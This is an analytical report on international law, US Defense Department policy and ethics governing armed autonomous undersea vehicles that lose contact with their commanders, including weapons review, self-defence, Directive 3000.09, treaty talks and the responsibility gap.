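For more than a century, international law has required some weapons to become harmless in certain circumstances. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid mines that endangered merchant ships. In response, governments adopted Hague Convention VIII in 1907. It covers contact mines and, in one short clause, torpedoes.

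| Weapon | When it must become harmless | Possible equivalent for a UUV |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it | Losing contact |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose | Leaving the patrol box |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its target | Reaching the end of its mission |

*From technology to law* proposes a similar rule for unmanned craft. Remotely operated craft would neutralise themselves within an hour after the operator lost control or oversight, and fully autonomous ones would do so after losing contact with headquarters. Besides the rules of 1907, the San Remo Manual offers some support, since it forbids laying mines unless they neutralise themselves when they come loose or when control over them "is otherwise lost". Making craft harmless by default when control or contact is lost would fit the purpose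 of these rules, which is to keep undirected weapons from sinking innocent ships.

However, the proposal is explicitly for future law. Existing law allows an anchored mine to stay armed for months without a link to anyone, as CAPTOR did. Since nobody can communicate with such a mine, "control" over it seems to mean that it is still where its owners put it and works as they intended. By that standard, a UUV inside its box with reliable navigation is still under control even if nobody can reach it, but one that has drifted outside is not, like a mine that has broken loose.

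The comparison with an anchored mine also has a weakness, because the San Remo Manual requires states to announce armed mines unless the mines can detonate only against military objectives. A navy that wants the freedom the law gives to anchored mines should therefore either publish the vehicle's operating area, which few navies are likely to do, or show that the vehicle attacks only lawful targets.

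Hague VIII gives a good reason to lock the weapon when the vehicle is lost, damaged or past its time limit, but a weaker one to lock it whenever the vehicle is silent. The proposed one-hour rule would prevent a shot in the strait if the vehicle had already been silent for a day, but not if contact failed when the submarine appeared, because the ten minutes would run out 50 minutes before the torpedo locked.

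### Reviewing the weapon before it leaves port

Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined it, including Britain and Australia, to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. Calling a UUV a warship might exempt the hull from review, but its torpedo and the software that selects targets would still need review as means of warfare.

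In an article on autonomous weapons, Schmitt separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful against any target, whereas a rifle is lawful even though someone can shoot a civilian with it. Most lawyers would class an autonomous UUV, like the rifle, as a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully. Heintschel von Heinegg takes that view in *Unmanned Maritime Systems* and adds that each use must comply with the law on targeting.

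Approving a vehicle once would not be enough, because it might be lawful in a deep-water area that only enemy submarines are likely to enter and unlawful in a strait that neutral submarines use. Reviewers would need its error rates for the waters where the navy plans to send it, measured on vessels that were not in its training data. A software update could change those rates, so they would have to review updates too.

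A weapons review also does not address whether a state may use force at all. A navy could send out a thoroughly tested and approved vehicle and still start a war illegally.

### Using force before a war

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. A torpedo fired at a ship with 300 people aboard would almost certainly qualify, but a sonar pulse or a close approach would not.

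States disagree about whether they may act before the attack begins. Some read Article 51 literally and say they may not. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack and often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, argued afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States now uses a looser test, under which an attack can be imminent without being immediate. An attack by a submarine that really was ten minutes from firing would probably meet either test.

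The harder problem would be proof. In April 1988, the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. In its 2003 judgment, the Court left open the possibility that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. But it rejected the American claim of self-defence, in part because the evidence that Iran had laid the mine was inconclusive. It also called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no allowance for a government's discretion. A state whose UUV sank a submarine on suspicion would have to prove its claim of self-defence with a sonar recording and a confidence score. If the software was wrong, having relied on it in good faith would be a weak defence.

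Force is also necessary only if milder measures would not be enough. If a coded warning would let the ship turn and ready its decoys, the vehicle's navy would find it hard to justify firing a torpedo without sending that warning. The warning in step 5 of the strait order therefore has a legal purpose as well as a practical one.

Navies turn these principles into rules of engagement. In the American rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. A commander may respond to either, but should give the other side a warning and a chance to withdraw if time allows. Crews have misjudged intent with fatal results, both by holding fire and by firing. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and its missiles killed 37 of them. Fourteen months later, the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian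 airliner. If a UUV had to be certain of hostile intent before firing, an attack like the one on the *Stark* would be more likely to succeed, but if it treated every doubtful approach as hostile, it would repeat the error of the *Vincennes*.

### Defending a machine, and defending a ship

Unit self-defence is a commander's authority to use force against an actual or imminent attack on the unit. The law is unsettled on whether this authority covers a vehicle with no one aboard.

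There is a reasonable case that the vehicle may use force to defend itself. It is part of a state's armed forces, and if it could never defend itself, an opponent could destroy a whole fleet at little risk. *From technology to law* notes that force against a drone with warship status could amount to an armed attack, depending on the circumstances. Governments that accept remote crews for warships could also say that the officer ashore is the commander and exercises the authority to use force in self-defense through the mission order.

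The case against letting a vehicle use force on its own is stronger when the force is lethal. Navies give commanders this authority largely so that they can use their judgment on the spot to protect the people under them. An unmanned vehicle has no crew to protect, and when contact fails, no commander is there to judge the situation. *From technology to law* adds that if the drone is a weapon and not a warship, attacking it would not by itself be an armed attack, though it might still be an unlawful use of force. Governments have also reacted less strongly to losing machines than to losing people. Fiveson (2020), in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, discusses Iran's attack on an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, which many people saw as the start of a war. The United States declined to respond in kind. President Trump said he had called off a strike because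 it might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of a drone.

By the same reasoning, killing fifty submariners to save a UUV would be hard to justify, and killing a boarding party to prevent a seizure like the one in 2016 would be even harder to justify. Decoys, evasive movement and erasing the vehicle's codes would usually be enough.

In the strait, though, the vehicle would be protecting 300 people. A state may defend its ships with an uncrewed weapon, such as a missile fired from shore. American rules treat the defence of other US forces nearby as part of unit self-defence. Kraska reports that the second edition of the Newport Manual has a new section on defending merchant ships. Under it, a state's forces may use necessary and proportionate force to protect ships under its flag from unlawful attack outside foreign territorial waters.

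The law sets further conditions for defending an allied ship. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that a state may defend another only if the victim state declares itself under attack and asks for help. Allies can arrange much of this in advance, but a vehicle out of contact cannot receive a request during the ten minutes. Its order would have to specify whose ships it may protect, and its software would have to identify the ship as well as the submarine.

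None of these rules expressly requires a human to make the decision at the moment of firing. A government could argue that the officer who wrote the order made the decision, much as an officer does when laying a mine. Critics would reply that necessity and imminence must be judged on each occasion, and that an officer who has never seen the submarine cannot have judged them. The critics have the better argument as long as the software cannot reliably infer the submarine's intent, because the order then depends on an intent that nobody has established. Government policies, such as US directive 3000.09, may add stricter conditions.

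### The strait in war and in peace

The altered strait order, under which the vehicle fires when no reply comes, could be lawful if the two states were at war. The vehicle would have to attack only submerged contacts, stay inside its box, hold fire when a civilian ship was within the torpedo's reach and stop if the contact surfaced. Its permission to fire would have to expire within hours. The navy would also need good evidence that its software could tell enemy submarines from neutral and friendly ones in that strait, which published research does not provide. A navy could partly make up for this by keeping its own submarines out of the box and warning neutral governments to keep theirs out, although neutral captains would not have to obey.

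In the running case, the states are still at peace, so the same order would be very hard to defend. A human captain with convincing evidence of an imminent attack might lawfully fire, but the vehicle has only its software's estimate of what another captain intends. If that estimate were wrong, the vehicle's own state would have committed the armed attack, and the submarine's state could respond in self-defence. Kraska writes that, under the Newport Manual's second edition, even minimal armed force by one state against another starts an armed conflict. The first edition had reported that isolated incidents at sea might not start one. Warning the ship and holding fire would avoid these problems if the vehicle was lawfully in the area.

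The legal position would change if the submarine fired. The vehicle would no longer have to predict an attack, because a torpedo launch is a hostile act that sonar can often detect. It would still have to identify the vessel that fired and its target, and its navy would have to show that sinking the submarine was necessary to prevent further shots and not merely a punishment. An order that allowed the vehicle to fire only after such a launch would be much easier to defend legally, but the vehicle would respond too late to prevent the first shot.

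## What do governments allow, and what have treaty talks agreed?

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and international law does not expressly require a human decision at the moment of firing, so much depends on the rules that governments set for their own forces. The United States has published the most detailed rules. They do not forbid a UUV from choosing and attacking a target while it is out of contact, but senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon first. Britain, Australia, China and Russia have published less.

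### The rule on lost communications

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required engineers to design any semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform so that, if communications degraded or failed, it would not select and engage new targets by itself. It could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The department's 2017 amendment updated titles and references but kept this rule.

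The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version now in force, omits the rule. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its glossary, among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. The Department did not explain in the new text why it left the rule out. Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters on the revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

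The omission is probably minor for most purposes. The 2012 rule set a condition for semi-autonomous weapons, but a navy could ask senior officials to approve a UUV that chose its own targets when jammed. The 2023 text has a similar effect. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously, and a UUV that starts choosing targets when it loses contact plainly has such a mode.

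But the old rule was also an instruction to engineers, and nothing equally firm has replaced it. Suppose a software fault makes a supposedly semi-autonomous UUV fire at a contact that no operator selected when its link times out. A design that allowed this would have broken an explicit requirement in the 2012 text. The 2023 text instead requires designers to reduce the chance of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, so compliance depends on a judgment about how much risk to accept. The glossary adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

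### What still limits the weapon

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is now the main limit, and it depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group" that an operator can select. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts, but a general class or model does not. A UUV would therefore still be semi-autonomous if an officer selected one submarine that an aircraft had just tracked out of port, but not if the officer selected "any Kilo-class submarine in the strait".

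The limits of a group are less clear once its members move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The same uncertainty would arise much sooner underwater. If the UUV loses the selected submarine for six hours and then detects another contact nearby, its software has to determine whether this is the same vessel. If the software wrongly concludes that it is, the UUV would attack a vessel that no human chose.

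In 2012, the Department also required weapons to complete their engagements within the time commanders and operators intended. In 2023, it added geographic limits and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If the link is down, no operator can provide that input, so the weapon must end the engagement.

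This rule is useful for a torpedo that is about to leave the patrol box. It restrains a UUV inside the box much less, because commanders choose the limits. If they intend the vehicle to attack anywhere in its box for 14 days, an attack on day 13 is within the limits even if nobody has heard from the vehicle since day one. Commanders would have to add recent contact as a limit themselves, for example by having permission to fire lapse after a few hours of silence.

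These provisions rest on a general requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately left this phrase open. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level varies with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security. A government could argue that an officer exercises enough judgment by choosing the strait, the target type and the time limit. A critic could answer that the officer still hasn't judged whether the particular submarine being targeted is about to fire.

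Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not use that phrase, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no operator after activation.

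### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before the military can field it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve fielding.

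The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding it, they also need results from tests in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. For the UUV in the strait, the tests would have to include neutral submarines, decoys and jamming. Reviewers could hardly conclude from the published results on ship classification alone that the software was ready.

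Two other conditions are hard to meet for any vehicle that spends days underwater. First, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Engineers ashore might write a correction in an hour, but the vehicle could not install it until contact returned. Second, the Department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A submerged UUV could meet this condition only by detecting its own unintended behaviour, or by disarming on a timer regardless of how it has behaved.

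Officials approve a weapon for particular purposes. If its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon can fall outside that approval, and it then needs both reviews again. Approval for the deep ocean should therefore not carry over to a busy strait. The word "substantially" leaves room for dispute, particularly over routine software updates.

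The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The waiver clause in the 2023 directive omits that limit, but another part of the directive still requires the armed services to have lawyers review their autonomous weapons.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. Congress can look for a pattern of abuse in these notices, but it cannot use them to stop a particular mission, because a UUV could leave port under a waiver and return from a 14-day patrol before the notice was due.

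Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the services had avoided proposing one. Either way, there is no public record of how strictly the three officials would judge an armed UUV.

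The review also starts fairly late. Horowitz said the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests and exercises. An American team could build a prototype UUV that selects targets and test it on a range before asking for either approval.

### Mines, and weapons that defend machines

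The directive does not apply to mines, so CAPTOR, a moored capsule that released a torpedo at passing submarines, would not have needed senior review, and neither would its planned successor, Hammerhead. A mobile UUV with a similar torpedo and software would need two approvals. The distinction makes some sense because a UUV can search a much larger area, but it also gives navies a reason to call their weapons mines. The directive does not define mines in a way that settles whether a vehicle counts as one if it swims to a position, waits on the seabed for a month and then attacks.

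The directive covers some autonomous weapons but exempts them from senior review. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised weapons, such as automatic guns that shoot down missiles, that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Department added supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. An armed UUV, or a weapon guarding one, could fall under this exemption.

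The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, but the Pentagon's dictionary counts ships as materiel, so a crewed submarine would probably qualify even though its crew would die with it. The exemption for crewed platforms requires that the weapon be intercepting an attempted "time-critical or saturation" attack as part of local defence. The clause on uncrewed vessels has no such condition, so read literally, it gives a navy more latitude to defend an uncrewed vessel than a crewed one. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a revision could easily correct it.

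The threatened ship in the strait has 300 people aboard, so the exemption for crewed platforms is the more relevant one. It now includes "networked" defence, in which the weapon and the platform it protects are in different places. An autonomous weapon that intercepted a torpedo already heading for the ship would easily qualify. An attack on a submarine that has not fired would be harder to describe as intercepting an attempted attack. A UUV that cannot communicate with the ship or anyone else is also not part of a network in any useful sense.

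### Can a weapon be supervised when its link is down?

Both exemptions depend on an operator supervising the weapon. A navy could argue that a weapon meets this condition if it is designed for supervision. The directive describes an operator-supervised weapon as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", and engineers can design a UUV with an acoustic link and a stop command. On this view, the vehicle still counts as operator-supervised when the link fails.

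However, the definition also requires that operators be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. The glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. If jamming is enough to prevent the operator from intervening, the system does not meet the definition. This is the better reading of the text, and it also fits the reason for the exemption, because officials can more safely skip a review when somebody can stop a mistake.

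A UUV could meet the definition by locking its weapon whenever the link fails, so that it could fire only while somebody could stop it. That design does not justify a vehicle that fires when it has lost contact.

Even a working link may be too slow. Over a link as poor as the worst one off La Spezia, a report and its reply could take about as long as a torpedo needs to travel five kilometres. An officer who learned of a shot only after launch would have almost no chance of stopping it, even if the vehicle could relay the order to the torpedo through a wire. To supervise the attack, the officer would need to hear of it some minutes before launch, in time to object.

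### The strait order under the directive

An American UUV could fall into several categories, depending on its mission order.

| How the vehicle uses force | Likely category | Senior approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at a contact that an officer selects by live message | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Fires while out of contact at a submarine that an officer selected earlier | Semi-autonomous, provided it has not confused that submarine with another | None |
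| Fires on silence at any contact it classifies as a hostile submarine about to attack | Autonomous | Two, or a waiver |
| Defends itself while an operator can still stop it | Operator-supervised | None |
| Uses noise to confuse an incoming torpedo | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | None |
| Lays mines that later attack by themselves | Outside the directive, as far as the mines are concerned | None for the mines |

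The vehicle is semi-autonomous under the strait order but autonomous under the altered version, which has it fire if no message arrives. An officer could make that change in a minute. But the directive bars combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations, from using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption without specific approval. An admiral in the region could not lawfully rewrite step 5 without that approval, even in a crisis.

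Even with approval, the people who use the weapon must follow their rules of engagement. In the running case, no war has begun, so those rules would probably stop the altered order.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on 3 September, so the directive should have changed by now. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, which CSIS notes is its first fixed review schedule.

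No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, which could include rules for weapons that lose contact.

The memorandum does not mention lost communications, but its general requirements point in two directions. Its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that the memorandum revoked Biden-era guardrails the administration considered too restrictive and grew out of a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. A revision with the same aim might speed up approvals or widen exemptions.

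However, the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a UUV that is out of contact. If the Pentagon applied the definition strictly, it would have to lock such a vehicle's weapon until contact resumes or write an exception. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be a modest step towards the strict reading. It would settle what semi-autonomous vehicles must do but would still let senior officials approve autonomous ones.

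The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved measures to put part of the policy into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The senators took that phrase from the directive without defining it, so the bill would give the existing standard more legal force but would not clarify how it applies to a vehicle out of contact.

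### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the military's twelfth combatant command on 30 September. The command is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports these deadlines from an internal memo of 30 November in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing authority if Congress did not act.

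The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. It is not yet clear whether its commander would direct UUVs on patrol or only supply them to the admirals who do. If the commander did direct them, the 2023 directive's duties for combatant commanders would apply, including the ban on unapproved changes. A headquarters devoted to autonomous weapons might write better mission orders than staff who see one UUV a year. But it would also have a strong interest in getting its weapons approved, so the officials who review them should remain outside it.

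### Britain, Australia, China and Russia

Britain's main statement is the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not always require a live link, because it accepts that people can control a weapon by setting its operating limits or by supervising it in real time. A UUV with a small patrol area and a short list of permitted targets might therefore be acceptable while out of contact. Since the ministry judges each case by its context and has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, outsiders cannot tell which weapons it would allow.

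Australia described its approach in a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Control builds up in stages, from legal review, design and testing to training, planning, rules of engagement and checks after an operation. This approach suits a submarine force, which has always relied on instructions given before departure. But it also makes it easy to treat these earlier decisions as a substitute for a human decision during an encounter. Planners can decide where a Ghost Shark patrols, but they cannot know what the captain of a vessel it meets two weeks later will intend.

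These differences could matter to the AUKUS partners as they develop shared payloads for UUVs. Two allies could put the same torpedo and software into similar vehicles, but one might need approval from three named officials while the other relied on a ministry's assessment of context. Before the vehicles patrolled together, the allies would need to agree on what a vehicle should do by default when it loses contact with its commanders. Otherwise, a commander might not know whether an ally's vehicle in the adjacent patrol area would hold fire.

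China has supported a ban in principle but defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 paper for the talks defined a weapon as unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any navy would want such a weapon. A UUV with a timer that disarms it can be stopped, in a sense, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it chose its own targets.

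Another Chinese paper, from 2022, described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A UUV that fires while out of contact doesn't meet this description, because nobody can suspend it until the link returns. It therefore seems to fit neither China's description of acceptable weapons nor its description of unacceptable ones. China could therefore object to another country's vehicle without ruling out a similar one of its own.

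Russia has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. In its papers for the talks, it accepts that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons and mentions limits on targets, time and area as ways to do so, but it leaves each state to choose its own methods. Its working definition of these weapons excludes ordnance (munitions such as bombs and torpedoes). The definition might therefore exclude a vehicle that is itself the warhead, such as Poseidon, but it would cover a reusable UUV that carries torpedoes.

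These papers are weak evidence of how any of the four navies would program a vehicle. Diplomats wrote the Chinese and Russian papers for a negotiation, and none of the four governments has published what an armed UUV should do by default when it cannot reach human commanders.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any member can block a result. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

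In 2019, the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In its 2023 report, the group added that, where necessary to comply with the law, states should limit the targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Both the strait order and the altered version that allows firing on silence would satisfy most of these limits. Neither document binds states as a treaty would.

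By 2025 the group was working on a draft that described autonomous weapons and called for human judgment and control suited to the context. The group's mandate was to develop elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty, and to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Even with a mandate to negotiate, states would still have to write a text, and a new protocol would bind only those that accepted it. A navy preparing a patrol in 2027 would therefore still depend on existing law and its own government's rules.

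Support for a treaty is much wider outside the consensus group. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution in 2025. A large majority in the Assembly could start negotiations elsewhere, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the countries most likely to deploy armed UUVs might not take part.

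Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those meant to attack people directly. It would allow all others to attack only targets that are military by nature, such as warships. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use and keep them away from civilians. Humans would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

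An armed UUV could meet several of these conditions more easily than a weapon on land, because a hostile submarine is military by nature and few civilians travel underwater. But a vehicle that fires when nobody can reach it fails the condition on supervision, however small its patrol area. Its effects may also be too unpredictable if its navy cannot say which neutral submarines the software is likely to mistake for hostile ones. Of the positions described here, the ICRC's would most clearly rule out firing while out of contact with commanders.

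### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

In direct talks in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment covers a nuclear-armed unmanned undersea vehicle, but not one armed only with conventional torpedoes.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The understanding he described is broader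 than the one on nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks contained it.

The two formulas would have different effects in the strait. An officer who writes a mission order that lets a vehicle fire when it cannot reach commanders is arguably "involved" in the decision to attack, so Bessent's version might allow it. Keeping the vehicle "always under human control" sounds stricter, and a UUV that nobody can stop would meet that standard only if limits set in advance count as control. The governments would have to agree on this before either could accuse the other of breaking the understanding. They would also struggle to check compliance, because a vehicle that attacks when out of contact can have the same hull, sonar and torpedo as one that holds fire.

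## Who is responsible, and is delegating the decision wrong in itself?

Under the strait order, the torpedo stays locked until an officer permits a shot at a named contact. If it sinks the wrong submarine, that officer has to answer for the decision. The altered order lets the vehicle fire when no reply comes, so no officer has to answer for approving that particular shot.

Suppose a navy extends the altered order from 14 days to 28 and sends the vehicle out. The last message from shore arrives on day one. On day 22 the software classifies a contact as a hostile submarine about to fire, gets no reply and launches the torpedo. The contact is a neutral submarine passing through, and its crew of fifty die.

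### Programmer, commander or machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try.

The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

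Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, so punishing the commander is unfair.

Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow argues that a machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still risk a moral person's death. The closest comparison is child soldiers, who can act independently but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

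Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because respect for an enemy requires someone who can accept responsibility for killing them, and because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Philosophers call the absence of anyone who can accept that responsibility the responsibility gap.

The argument applies only partly to the vehicle in the strait. The vehicle follows fixed steps, and its classifier does not change during the mission. Engineers cannot say which contact it will attack, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong, so it resembles artillery more than a child soldier. It would be harder to hold anyone responsible if the software kept learning at sea or a language model could rewrite the plan. A navy that wants someone to be answerable should keep both out of the system that controls the weapon.

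### Commanders, states and courts

One reply to Sparrow is that a commander can accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and say that the person who accepts it must have sufficiently high standing. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead spreads responsibility across the whole chain of command.

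A signature would show who must answer for the attack on day 22, but that person would have known very little about it. An artillery officer usually has recent information about the target area. The officer who signed the 28-day order knew where the vehicle would patrol, but not who would be there three weeks later.

The officer did control how long the permission lasted, and could have made it lapse after six hours of silence. This weakens Sparrow's worry about unfairness. It would be unfair to blame the officer for not knowing about the neutral submarine, but fair to blame the officer for letting a vehicle kill based on information that was certain to go out of date.

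In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. They write about civilian AI agents, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence. They argue that a person who sets an agent's limits in advance owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against. The person owes this even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular harm, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The explanation may justify what happened, excuse it or expose the person to blame. The paper also rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided, so a vehicle's commander and its manufacturer could each be fully answerable.

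This gives the dead submariners' families someone to question without presuming guilt. But the commander could explain only why the vehicle had permission to attack submarines of a certain description. Sparrow's objection still holds in part, because nobody decided to attack this particular submarine and so nobody could give the families a human reason for that choice.

States are responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, however long a vehicle has been out of contact. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Nobody aboard the ship was punished. A state could therefore pay compensation for an attack like the one on day 22 without identifying anyone who made a bad decision.

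Criminal law can hold individuals responsible. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a paper by the legal scholar Neha Jain on doctrines that might fill the gap. One possibility is recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. If the commander knew from tests that the software often mistook neutral submarines for hostile ones and signed a 28-day order anyway, prosecutors would have a plausible case. If the tests had wrongly suggested that the software was reliable, the commander might be negligent at most, or blameless.

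The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge. A charge of attacking civilians would not fit here, because the victims are a warship's crew. The commander would more likely face a charge such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty under national law, so the state that sent the vehicle would decide whether to prosecute.

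The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes. It presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime, which a UUV cannot do. But it might apply to an admiral who knew that a junior officer was sending out vehicles with criminally reckless orders.

### Control without a live link

Diplomats began demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons before they had agreed on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it with two necessary conditions, neither of which mentions a communications link.

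They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. They give the example of software that gave the right answers when telling wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A sonar classifier that has learned the background noise of a particular day fails this condition in the same way.

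The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it may do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know the classifier's weaknesses but think the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the classifier. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

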